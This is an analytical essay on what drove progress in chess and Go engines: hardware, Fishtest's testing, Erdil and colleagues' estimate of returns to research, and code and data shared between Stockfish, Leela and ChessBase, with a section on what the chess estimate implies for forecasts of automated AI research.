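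KataGo's later history is a rare case in which the direction of the hardware effect is clear. Training ELF took about 27,000 V100 GPU-days, while the stronger KataGo networks of 2022 had taken somewhat over 15,000. Better methods must therefore have produced the whole improvement and also offset the drop in computation. Between KataGo's own early and later networks, however, training computation grew about 29-fold, and nobody has separated the effect of that increase from the effect of changes in method.

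### AlphaZero against Stockfish 8

The best-known result in this area is much harder to interpret. In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 64 points to 36 without losing a game. According to the chess news site chess24, critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory for its table of stored positions, ran on an unusual number of processor threads, and could not save time for difficult positions because it had a fixed minute per move.

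Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), published a longer match under different conditions.

| | 2017 match | Match published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per side + 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish 8's machine | 64 threads, 1 GB table | 44 cores, championship settings |
| AlphaZero's machine | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
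| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

The 95 per cent ranges are about 67 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The complaints may therefore have been justified, although the results show that Stockfish's settings were not the main reason for its defeat. DeepMind changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

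AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish won a substantial number of games with White when it had the book. The book may not fully explain those wins, because DeepMind randomly varied AlphaZero's openings to avoid repeated games, and Silver and colleagues note that this caused some losses.

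A more basic problem is that the two programs run on different chips. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network is designed for them or for graphics processors. *AlphaZero* (2018) compares one of these TPUs to a Titan V, a commercial graphics card, but warns that the designs are not directly comparable. Counting positions does not allow a fair comparison either, because AlphaZero did far more work on each of its roughly 60,000 positions a second than Stockfish did on each of its 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, so its advantage outweighed a tenfold cut in its own playing compute. No such factor can be given for the advantage of its method over Stockfish's on equal hardware, because no machine runs both programs as intended.

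The match score also does not account for AlphaZero's training or Stockfish's years of test games. In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training. By then it had used about 20,000 TPU-hours. With less training, the same algorithm running on the same four chips was weaker than Stockfish. The victory required both the method and the training compute, so credit for it cannot be divided between them.

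### Leela's transformers and a small training run in 2026

Current engines have advanced well beyond the AlphaZero of 2017. Leela Chess Zero began as an open-source recreation of it, with a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop in one corner needs several layers to reach the opposite corner. Leela's newer networks are transformers, in which every square can draw on every other square within a single layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines one with 15 layers that represents each square by 768 numbers. Another, BT4, also has 15 layers but uses 1,024 numbers per square, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

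Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, changed how a transformer represents where the squares are in relation to one another. Their networks calculate this from the position, so the connection between two squares can depend on whether, for instance, a rook could move between them. In 2,000 games between Leela with a transformer of 191 million weights and Leela with an older convolutional network of 195 million, the transformer led by over 100 points at all three time limits.

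The two networks are similar in size, so size does not explain the gain, but their training differed. The transformer learned from stored games that a strong Leela network had played in 2024, so better games may account for some of the 100 points. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the new design, Monroe and colleagues trained networks of about 4 million weights on the same data and changed only how the networks represent the relations between squares. Without search, the new method was worth 83 points more than the simplest alternative. It also matched that alternative with about 60 per cent of the computation.

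Reusing stored games also makes it harder to count the computation behind an engine's strength. Monroe and colleagues point out that generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, and they avoided this step by reusing Leela's games. The computation reported for training their network therefore excludes most of the computation on which its strength depends. The same is true of Stockfish's networks, which learn from positions that Leela has evaluated.

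Testers still have no neutral machine for comparing the two designs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela 3444 on CCRL's 40/15 list in April 2026. Yet Leela with the new type of network has beaten Stockfish in a TCEC knockout cup final and won two other TCEC events with many engines. The versions, machines and numbers of games differ too much to tell how far hardware explains the conflicting results.

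In a study from September 2026, Braun trained a strong chess network on a small budget. He started from random weights and used eight graphics processors for two and a half days, with 3.25 million games. With 100,000 searches per move, the network scored 53 per cent against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 nodes, which he converts to a rating of about 3,251. Going from 100 searches per move to 1,000 added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the last added 137. Part of this decline occurred because the larger searches examined several positions at once, so each position was chosen with less information.

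He also found that techniques that do well when tested alone can fail in the full training cycle. One program varied the amount of search by position. Its choices agreed better with those of a much deeper search, but the networks trained with it were 60 to 100 points weaker. Another program stopped searches early and saved 14 per cent of the nominal search effort, but it shortened the training cycle by only about 3 per cent because the processors were busy with other work at the same time. Neither of its two settings had a measurable effect on strength.

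Braun's run took 480 processor-hours, compared with 45,000 TPU-hours for AlphaZero's training games. These figures do not show that better methods have made training almost 100 times as efficient, because the chips are different and the two engines have no common rating. Braun also began with techniques that the developers of AlphaZero and KataGo had published after much larger experiments. He could measure what each technique contributes to his engine by repeating the run without it. However, such runs, like matches between finished engines, cannot show whether researchers with only eight processors would have discovered the techniques, so computing power's share of the historical progress remains unknown.

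## Whether more testing produced faster progress

On rating lists, Stockfish gained about 120 points in the 12 months after its developers began using Fishtest in early 2013. It had finished third and fifth in the first two TCEC seasons, in 2010 and 2011, then finished second twice in 2013 and won in 2014. If the extra testing caused this rise, computing power helped to improve the program itself, but anyone comparing the finished engines in a match would count that improvement as a software gain.

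### The first year of Fishtest

In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, the tester Adam Hair measured Stockfish's progress month by month. He tested 57 versions, made up of one development version per month and the official releases. Each pair of versions played 100 games on the same kind of processor, for a total of 159,600 games. The ratings have errors of 6 to 8 points. The last row below comes from his April 2017 update.

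| Twelve months to | Gain in self-play |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | 216 |
| February 2015 | 84 |
| February 2016 | 80 |
| February 2017 | 90 |

The first-year gain is larger than the 120 points on rating lists because these versions played only one another. The 120 points are 56 per cent of the first-year gain, close to the 60 per cent for versions 3 to 13.

Stockfish made no net gain in the five months before Fishtest. The September 2012 release and the February 2013 development version have the same rating. A version from late December is 32 points weaker than either, so the developers' changes had made the program worse for part of that winter. But five months is a short baseline, and Stockfish probably improved faster on average between its first release in 2008 and 2012.

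The timing of the gains within the first year also suggests that more testing helped. Stockfish gained only 12 points in the two months to 19 April 2013, then 42 in the following month. Costalba posted about Fishtest on the Talkchess forum on 1 May, which may have brought in volunteers. However, an equally large gain came between August and September, so either jump may just reflect a few good ideas. Many of the first year's changes affected the search, since the average depth rose from 16.5 to 19.2 ply. Over the next two years the depth hardly changed, although the ratings kept rising.

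Stockfish also improved much more than the leading engine. Houdini, the top single-processor engine on both the CCRL and CEGT lists, gained 7 points on CCRL's and 18 on CEGT's in 2013, according to rebel13.nl's tables. But a weaker engine can catch up by adopting methods that stronger engines already use, so Houdini's gain is a poor guide to what Stockfish would have gained without Fishtest.

Large gains had also occurred without a volunteer network. In the discussion of Hair's results, Laskos compared Stockfish's pace with that of Rybka, a privately developed engine. A forum member posting as Ozymandias replied with old CCRL ratings. On four processors, Rybka 3 was rated 101 points above version 2.3.2a, which had led the list the year before.

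Over a longer period, the pace at the top changed little. From 2006 to 2012, the best single-processor rating rose by about 40 points a year on CCRL and 44 on CEGT. From 2012 to 2019, before Stockfish had a neural network, it rose by 40 and 48. Draws compress the ratings of the best engines, so progress may have accelerated somewhat even though the ratings rose at a steady pace. Still, these lists show little sign of a large effect of Fishtest on the best available engine.

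### What else changed

In his blog post *Stockfish Progression*, Hair credits Fishtest with a dramatic increase in Stockfish's strength, but he also writes that Fishtest and GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, together made Stockfish a truly open project. GitHub lets strangers propose changes, so part of the gain in 2013 may have come from more ideas rather than better testing.

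Fishtest also brought stricter statistics and new contributors, with over 900 developers and testers taking part by about the end of 2016. Testing methods were improving throughout computer chess. Hair recalled that when he joined the forum, programmers were only beginning to accept proper methods and had few tools for applying them. Laskos added that Komodo and Houdini had almost matched Stockfish's progress, and that competent testing frameworks had appeared over the previous five years or so.

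Rival engines therefore cannot serve as a comparison group that lacked better testing. Hair notes that successful ideas from Fishtest influenced other engines, so rivals also benefited from it directly, and comparing Stockfish with them would understate Fishtest's value. The slower gains after February 2014 have several possible causes too. For example, Costalba stepped down as maintainer in June of that year and a group of volunteers took over.

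### More testing and smaller gains

By the end of 2016, volunteers had supplied Fishtest with over 600 years of processor time for more than 15,000 tests. By November 2026, according to the project's own list of contributors, they had supplied more than 20,900 years and played over 10.3 billion games, or about 64 seconds of processor time per game. These totals are not exact. In May 2023 a developer corrected the list because its count of games was "not quite accurate" (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230528-1803* (2023) reproduces his note).

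Average yearly processor time for testing since 2017 has been about 13 times that of the first four years, but yearly rating gains did not grow in proportion. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, reports a tournament in which version 11 (2020) came out 206 to 242 points above version 7 (2016), depending on the openings. That is a gain of 52 to 60 points a year, less than in any year of Hair's series, though the comparison is rough because the tournament used faster games than his.

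An invented example shows why the value of more testing may depend on how much is already done. Programmers propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 raise the rating by one point and 900 lower it by one point. The tester plays the same number of games for each change and accepts those whose measured gain exceeds a threshold, which is set to give the largest total gain. Playing 77,000 games gives a standard error of one point, as in the earlier calculation for single games.

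| Games per change | Good changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 77,000 | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| 308,000 | 93 | 5 | 88 |
| 770,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Increasing the number of games from 19,000 to 77,000 multiplies the gain by about 20, but increasing it from 308,000 to 770,000 adds only 14 per cent, because nearly all the good changes have already been found. A project that moves from weak to adequate testing could therefore improve suddenly, as Stockfish did in 2013, and gain much less from later increases. Once testing is adequate, progress depends mainly on the supply of ideas.

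### A law of motion for software

Erdil and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to separate the effect of research effort from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They used a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model economic growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

For Stockfish, A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the engine needs half the computation to play equally well. The left side is the growth rate of A, and I is the current research input, measured by the number of tests that Fishtest completes. The constant θ sets the overall speed of growth.

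The exponent λ measures the returns to more input at a given moment. Doubling the number of tests doubles the growth rate of efficiency if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the program gets better. Their ratio, r = λ/β, measures the returns to research effort. When input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows r times as fast as input, because I^λ must rise just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β).

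Erdil and colleagues used 255 efficiency values, which they calculated from Stockfish's regression tests, and daily counts of completed tests since 2013. They fitted all the parameters together and estimated the errors by repeating the fit 100 times on resampled data.

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

By these values, doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow 31 per cent faster (2^0.392 = 1.31). Each doubling of efficiency slows its growth by 28 per cent if the number of tests stays the same. Fishtest would have to complete about 2.3 times as many tests to restore the earlier growth rate.

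The jump in rating when the neural network arrived in 2020 was hard to fit. Models of random growth often draw fluctuations from a normal distribution, which makes a jump of that size almost impossible unless ordinary fluctuations are also very large. Erdil and colleagues instead used a family of distributions with a long upper tail, which allows rare large gains. Even so, histories simulated with the fitted model seldom contain a similar jump.

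Two checks suggest that testing had some effect. If it had none (λ = 0), including it in the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the models with and without an effect of testing to the first 80 per cent of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which tests matter. Erdil and colleagues call this only a slight advantage, and they chose the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier split, the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for larger fluctuations.

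A simpler calculation divides the annual growth in efficiency, 55 per cent, by the annual growth in the number of tests, 23 per cent. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, but it attributes all growth in efficiency to growth in testing. In the formula, efficiency keeps rising even if the number of tests stays constant, though more slowly each year. The calculation would then divide by zero and make r infinite, although β and λ had not changed.

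### The conversion from Elo to efficiency

Erdil and colleagues did not measure efficiency directly. They converted a gain of ΔE rating points with the formula

A = e^(ΔE/142.987)

which makes a doubling of efficiency worth 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the conversion to them. It matches the developers' rule for small speed-ups in long games, but *Useful data* limits that rule to speed-ups below about 5 per cent. With eight times the thinking time, each doubling was worth only 73 points.

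Matches between old and new versions allow a more direct check. In long games, Stockfish 17 leads version 14 by 164 points, which the formula converts to a 3.1-fold efficiency gain. That is certainly too low, because version 14 still trailed when it had eight times as much time. The developers estimate a 16-fold gain, or four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 41 points.

Now suppose that a doubling is really worth 50 points throughout. The corrected efficiency is 2^(ΔE/50), which equals the published A raised to the power 99.1/50 = 1.98. It is almost the square. If B = A^k, the growth rate of B is k times that of A, and substituting this into the law of motion gives

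(1/B) × dB/dt = kθ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

The exponent λ stays the same, β falls to β/k, and r rises to kr. The next table applies this to several values of a doubling. The second column uses Stockfish's self-play gain of 631 points between versions 3 and 13.

| Points per doubling | Efficiency gain, versions 3 to 13 | β | r | Standard error of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 83 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
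| 73 | 400 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 6,300 | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.30 |
| 41 | 43,000 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 0.36 |

All four rows fit the ratings and test counts equally well because they describe the same history in different units. The uncertainty about which row to use is larger than the published standard error, which does not include it. Choosing between the rows requires matches played with different amounts of thinking time, and those matches show that no single value is right for the whole history.

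Efficiency also has no single value at any one time. For the same two versions of Stockfish, the factor is only about 6 in short games. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that some improvements save more computation in larger tasks. A more obvious measure, the number of nodes needed to reach a given depth, can mislead even more. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 ply, but Stockfish 17 reaches that depth partly by skipping more moves.

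### What a count of tests leaves out

The number of tests can understate the growth in computing, because tests tend to need more games as improvements become smaller. A test that Fishtest stops after 5,000 games counts the same as one that runs for over 400,000. Based on the totals for 2016 and 2026, processor time grew by very roughly 45 per cent a year, about twice as fast as the number of tests. Using processor time instead of the number of tests lowers the simple ratio of growth rates from 2.4 to about 1.2.

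The ratio is different again if the input is human effort. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 162 developers and 1,130 testers in June 2018, and 363 developers and 2,226 testers in July 2024. The number of developers grew by about 14 per cent a year, which gives a simple ratio of about 4. However, someone who submits one test a year counts as much in these figures as someone who works on Stockfish every evening. None of these ratios is a good estimate of r, but their spread shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of input.

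Erdil and colleagues warn that the right input to measure may be broader than one project. One could count only the people who work on leading chess engines, or all researchers who work on game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and this faster growth lowers the estimated return to effort.

The neural network of 2020 is the clearest case of a missing input. Nasu designed it for shogi, and the computation that trained it did not come from Stockfish's test games. Tests on Fishtest confirmed that the network was better, but running more tests in 2019 would not have produced the idea. In the fitted model, the jump appears as an unusually lucky result of testing. Later networks learned from positions that Leela had evaluated, and the large amount of computation behind those evaluations is also left out of the count.

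If these outside contributions grew along with the number of tests, the fit would attribute some of their effect to testing. If they came at unrelated times, they would mostly add noise.

### Progress may attract testing

Faster progress may also lead to more testing. After a breakthrough, programmers have more code to tune and may submit more tests, and the publicity may bring in volunteers. Progress would then be fast in months with many tests, even if the extra tests achieved little. If developers also responded to slowdowns by testing more, that would make testing look less useful than it is.

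Fishtest's rules create a small link of this kind. A change that passes its first test gets a second, while one that fails may not be tested again, so a good batch of ideas produces more completed tests than a bad batch of the same size. This probably accounts for little of the variation, since the developers reject nearly all changes.

Economists often deal with reverse causation by finding an instrument, in this case a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but found none that had enough data and was clearly more credible than assuming that progress does not affect testing. They therefore consider the evidence that testing matters in chess to be weak, even though it is statistically significant. An outage of the Fishtest server might serve as an instrument if it did not also stop developers from writing code.

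### Use in forecasts about AI research

Forecasters use r to ask what would happen if AI systems did the work of improving AI software. Erdil and colleagues cite as an example Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might advance. The report estimates r by dividing growth rates. On Erdil and colleagues' chess data, that method gives a value of r almost three times the one from the full fit.

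The argument depends on whether r exceeds 1. Suppose that hardware stays fixed and that research input I rises in proportion to software efficiency A, because more efficient AI systems can do more research on the same machines. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

With the published chess values, λ − β is −0.084, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 6 per cent longer than the one before. If a doubling of speed is worth 50 Elo points instead of 99, λ − β is +0.152, and each doubling of efficiency takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to about ten times the length of the first, by which point efficiency would be infinite. The formula produces this impossible result because it includes no limit on how efficient a program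 can become. Still, changing how one converts chess ratings is enough to turn a forecast of gradual slowing into one of runaway growth.

Even with the published conversion, the 95 per cent range for r is about 0.53 to 1.12, which includes both outcomes. The threshold also depends on the rest of the model. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues describe an economy in which output also builds up capital, which supports research. In that economy, growth accelerates without limit if r exceeds 1 − α, where α is the exponent of capital in production. If α were 0.3, the threshold would be 0.7, below the published estimate for chess.

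Estimates for other kinds of software do not settle the question. Erdil and colleagues report these values, measuring research input by the number of people who published papers on each subject.

| Software | Median estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

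Each of these estimates combines a single growth rate with assumptions about plausible values of λ and β. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred even the growth rate, using the comparison by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider and a two-year doubling time for hardware. Forecasters have reason to care about the chess estimate despite its many faults, because chess has by far the best data of the five.

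The chess estimate of λ also cannot be used to predict how automating research would affect progress if it increased only the number of ideas or only the computing power. The estimate describes how progress changed with the number of completed Fishtest runs, and each run requires both an idea and processor time. AI systems could write many more changes to Stockfish, but if the volunteers' machines were already busy, most of the new proposals would wait in the queue.

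### Experiments that could measure the effect

Stockfish's developers could vary the amount of testing at random, for instance by drawing lots each month to decide whether Fishtest uses all the volunteers' machines or only half. By the fitted λ, halving the number of tests would slow the growth of efficiency by 24 per cent. If Stockfish normally gained 40 points a year, it would gain about 0.8 points less in a month with half the tests. The difference between successive regression results has an error of 2 to 3 points, so detecting the loss would take about 20 months at each level, even if progress were otherwise perfectly steady. Longer regression matches would shorten the experiment. Ideas left untested in one month might also pass in the next, so the developers would need to keep each level for several months or discard the backlog.

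An experiment that randomised test priorities would need fewer resources. Stockfish's notes on Fishtest describe a queue in which the server can give some tests priority over others. If it assigned priorities at random, researchers could compare how many further successful changes came from ideas that got quick results and from ideas that got slow ones. This would measure the value of faster results while keeping total testing the same. Researchers could also use the queue to compare changes written by AI systems with those written by people, in rating points gained per hour of processor time, if authors' names were hidden from the maintainers.

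Researchers could also rerun the development of one release with weaker tests. They would take the changes proposed for that release, accept or reject each one using a tenth as many games, and play the resulting engine against the real one. Because both engines would draw on the same proposed changes, the rating gap would show how much the additional games contributed by helping developers choose better ones. The rerun would become less realistic as it went on, since programmers wrote the later changes for an engine that already contained the earlier ones. Some of those later changes would no longer fit the weaker engine, and nobody would have written the changes it needed instead.

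## What shared code and data contributed

Many of the ideas that Stockfish's developers have tested on Fishtest came from other projects. The design of Stockfish's neural network came from shogi, and much of its training data came from Leela. Stockfish's 2021 statement, *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*, credits collaboration with making the engine the strongest in the world, though the developers have an interest in that claim. "Open source" can also refer to several kinds of sharing, each of which needs different evidence.

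### Four kinds of sharing

| What developers share | Example | Evidence that it raised a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Code that others may reuse | Glaurung, which became Stockfish | Matches with and without the borrowed code |
| Ideas that others can read | The network design from shogi | Dates that show where the adopter found the idea, and matches with and without it |
| Volunteers' computing time | Fishtest | Progress at higher and lower levels of testing |
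| Training data | Positions evaluated by Leela | Networks that differ only in the data they learned from |

A project can publish its method, share its code, accept computing time from volunteers or release its training data without doing the others. DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. A company could accept computing time from volunteers and still keep its code secret. Stockfish's licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone copy, change and sell the program, provided that whoever receives a copy can also get the source code and has the same rights. Leela's developers publish their training data under a separate licence for databases, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021).

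A match can show how many points a borrowed part adds to a program, but the benefit of sharing also depends on what the developers would have used instead, which a match can't show.

### Code and ideas that moved between projects

Tord Romstad first released Glaurung in 2004. Marco Costalba made his own version and released it as Stockfish 1.0 in November 2008. For a while, each programmer copied the other's improvements. Romstad then gave up Glaurung because Stockfish was stronger. Costalba had started with a complete working engine, but nobody can measure how much this helped, because there is no version he wrote from scratch to compare with Stockfish.

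The rating gain from a later transfer is easier to measure. Ronald de Man maintained a copy of Stockfish that could read endgame tablebases, and the developers added this feature to the main program in 2014. In their tests, the tablebases added about 14.5 rating points to version 6, a gain that would have been the same if they had bought the code or written it themselves.

In an older case that is still disputed, some programmers accused Rybka's author of copying from Fruit, whose source code was public, to build his closed engine. In the forum thread *Stealing is only illegal the moment the judge strikes down their hammer*, Ed Schröder said that programmers had reached no consensus, and cited quotations from 16 of them. The dispute matters to the history of ratings because Rybka 3 produced much of the 2008 jump, about 180 points by Katja Grace's reckoning. If Rybka owed a lot to Fruit, published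 code contributed to one of the largest advances on record. Rybka's author could also have read Fruit's code for ideas and written his own, which would be much harder to detect in the finished program.

The transfer of the neural network from shogi to chess is much better documented. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, shogi engines such as YaneuraOu already ran the network inside a search based on Stockfish's, so code had gone from chess to shogi before the network went the other way. In June 2019, YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that the network could add around 100 rating points to Stockfish. The wiki also dates Hisayori Noda's first version for chess, built into Stockfish 10, to 2019. Noda wanted to prove the idea worked and to give something back to Stockfish's developers. Few chess programmers noticed until May 2020, when he released a version for testing after a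 forum member asked for it.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* acknowledges that the network originated in shogi. When the developers merged it that August, Stockfish gained about 93 points, close to what Isozaki had predicted more than a year earlier. Yu Nasu had published the design in 2018, in a Japanese paper with an English abstract, but Stockfish gained nothing from it for two years because someone who knew both games had to adapt it first.

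AlphaZero's method spread faster. On 9 January 2018, the month after DeepMind presented it, Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero, which he had adapted from the code of the Go engine Leela Zero. In its first TCEC season, in April 2018, Leela lost 25 of 28 games, and its only win came when the opponent crashed. DeepMind later published a fuller paper with previously undisclosed details of the network and training settings, which Leela's developers soon adopted. In May 2019, Leela beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the TCEC final.

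Leela's rise required more than a published method. Linscott started from another project's code, and volunteers generated the training games, more than 2.5 billion by June 2025, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. Leela therefore benefited from three of the four kinds of sharing. Nobody built a version that left out any one of them, so its victory doesn't show which mattered most.

### Leela's data in Stockfish's networks

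Stockfish's developers wrote in the announcement of version 13 that they and Leela's team would "join forces" on open engines, training tools and data. The first exchange came from an April Fools' joke. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how one of Leela's developers spent a weekend training a network of Stockfish's type on a few days of Leela's games. He wrote a converter between the two projects' data formats for this, and gave the converted positions to Stockfish's collection. Some of the data crashed Stockfish's training program, which led to the discovery of a three-year-old bug in Leela.

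On 14 June 2021, Stockfish adopted its first network trained on Leela's data. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) records three matches against the previous version.

| Match | Games | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Short games, fixed number | 10,000 | 3.6 ± 3.3 |
| Long games, fixed number | 10,000 | 2.7 ± 2.4 |
| Long games, stopped once the network had passed | 9,648 | about 5 |

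The third figure is probably too high, because a match that stops on a good result tends to exaggerate the gain. The first two have margins of error almost as large as the gains. The matches also didn't isolate the effect of the data. Since an earlier attempt with Leela's data, the developers had changed how many positions the training skipped, and they forgot to adjust the scaling of the evaluations as they had done before.

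For version 14, released in July, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. In their announcement, they called the freedom to combine the two collections "essential". They had also designed a larger network and written a faster training program, so the release's total gain does not show how much the data contributed.

The forum thread *Leela data worth +20 elo* (2022) gives a larger estimate. Dietrich Kappe, who trains networks, reported that in a test by Stockfish's developers, a network trained on data from both Leela and Stockfish was 20 points stronger than one trained on Stockfish's alone. His report is second-hand, but the comparison is closer to the one needed. Schröder guessed that the same improvement would be worth around 100 points to an engine rated 3200.

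The quality of Leela's evaluations probably matters more than the number of extra positions. Tomasz Sobczyk, a Stockfish developer, wrote in the same thread that the network needed about 4 billion positions to avoid overfitting, or learning its examples too closely to do well on new ones. He thought additional positions were worth perhaps 2 or 3 points. Other data can help less. Kappe reported in *Leela data publicly available for use* that he gained "maybe 10 elo" by adding about 250 million positions from a different engine's self-play to the 300 million he already had.

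The order of training matters too. Sobczyk said that training on Stockfish's data first and then on a mixture had always worked better than using the mixture throughout, though nobody knew why. A developer who had the same data but did not know this might have gained less from it.

Kappe regretted that nobody had tried to train a network purely on Stockfish data from before Leela. Such a network would be an even more useful comparison now, because Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions for version 19 and replaced every position's evaluation with one from a strong Leela network.

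### Open engines against closed ones

Another approach is to compare engines that have published source code with those that don't. Houdini and Komodo, both commercial engines, were Stockfish's main rivals for years. The table lists the TCEC finals in which Stockfish played one of them.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (2013) | Houdini 3 | 23–25 |
| 5 (2013) | Komodo | 23–25 |
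| 6 (2014) | Komodo | 35.5–28.5 |
| 7 (2014) | Komodo | 30.5–33.5 |
| 8 (2015) | Komodo | 46.5–53.5 |
| 9 (2016) | Houdini 5 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 11 (2018) | Houdini 6 | 59–41 |
| 12 (2018) | Komodo | 60–40 |
| 13 (2018) | Komodo | 55–45 |
| 22 (2022) | Komodo Dragon | 59.5–40.5 |

Stockfish won two of the first six matches and all of the last four. Since Season 11, either Stockfish or Leela has won every final. They also topped the Swedish list in May 2022, when Leela had 3591 points, 15 more than Stockfish 13 (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05*, 2022). Stockfish's developers wrote in the announcement of version 16 that top engine chess was "firmly in the hands" of open-source teams.

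Stockfish was just as open in 2013, when it lost both finals, as in 2018, when it won all of them. Its licence cannot by itself explain the change, unless the benefits build up slowly as more people contribute. From 2013, Stockfish also had Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to test proposed changes. If Houdini's or Komodo's developers had had the same computing power and as many people proposing changes, they might have kept up without publishing any code.

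Programmers of closed engines can read Stockfish's source code without sharing their own, so they have access to more ideas. Their engines still fell behind, so access to ideas is unlikely to explain the gap. The time and computers that volunteers give to Stockfish are a more likely explanation, because a rival cannot get them by reading code.

Stockfish's lead may also have grown partly because its commercial rivals improved more slowly, which would not have made Stockfish itself any stronger. Once a free engine was as strong as the paid ones, customers had less reason to buy an engine, and the owners of paid engines had less reason to pay for improvements. Testing this explanation would require sales figures and development budgets.

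An open project may survive the loss of its leaders more easily. Romstad left Stockfish around 2011 and Costalba stepped down in 2014, but other programmers could continue from the public code. Komodo's creator, Don Dailey, died during the TCEC season it won in 2013. But Komodo also continued, and beat Stockfish in two of the next three seasons, so being open was not a decisive advantage at the time.

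Tournament winners are also a selected group. Most open engines are far weaker than Stockfish. If more programmers publish their code than keep it secret, the best engine is likely to be open even if openness has no effect on strength. Results also depend on which engines enter. Torch, one of the engines that pushed hard for a place in the 2026 final, had never taken part before, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

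PlentyChess, another contender in 2026, trains on its own data, according to the slides *Beyond Stockfish and Leela*. If that was still true of the version that competed, an engine can reach the top division without training on Leela's positions. Stockfish might still have been weaker without them.

### ChessBase and Stockfish

The comparison also assumes that closed engines contain no open code, but at least one in the table did. ChessBase, a German software company, sold Houdini 6 and the newer Fat Fritz 2. Joost VandeVondele, then Stockfish's maintainer, objected to Fat Fritz 2 first. He described it in *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* as Stockfish with a few changed lines, including the name and list of authors, and a new network that ChessBase treated as its own property.

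According to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*, the case against Houdini 6 began when someone anonymously posted what they claimed was its source code, which closely resembled Stockfish's. In 2021, Romstad and another leading developer, Stéphane Nicolet, sued ChessBase in Munich for violating the GPL. They objected because customers had received neither the source code nor the rights that come with it, not because ChessBase sold engines based on Stockfish, which the licence allows.

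Stockfish and ChessBase settled their legal case, although the headline of the Free Software Foundation Europe's report, *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022), calls the outcome a win. Stockfish's announcement of the agreement states that the two ChessBase products in dispute are based on Stockfish and that ChessBase infringed the licence. ChessBase agreed to stop selling products with Stockfish code, and the two Stockfish developers in the case agreed to restore ChessBase's licence after a year and did not seek damages. Doggers reports in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* that ChessBase's owner, Matthias Wullenweber, confirmed that the announcement was accurate.

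This is much stronger evidence of copying than there is for Rybka. It also means that Houdini 6, a closed-source engine, owed part of its strength to Stockfish, its open-source opponent in the 2018 final. The agreement does not cover Houdini 3 or Houdini 5, and similarities in a later version do not prove that earlier ones were copied. The evidence is even weaker for Fire, another engine. Schröder counted it among the cases on which programmers agreed, but the tester Frank Quisinsky thought it was not based on Stockfish.

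Copying code can help the copier a great deal without advancing the field. By VandeVondele's account, ChessBase obtained a top engine by changing a few lines of existing code, a gain of hundreds or thousands of rating points over starting from nothing. But the best publicly available engine became no stronger. VandeVondele added that Fat Fritz 2 had failed to impress on independent rating lists.

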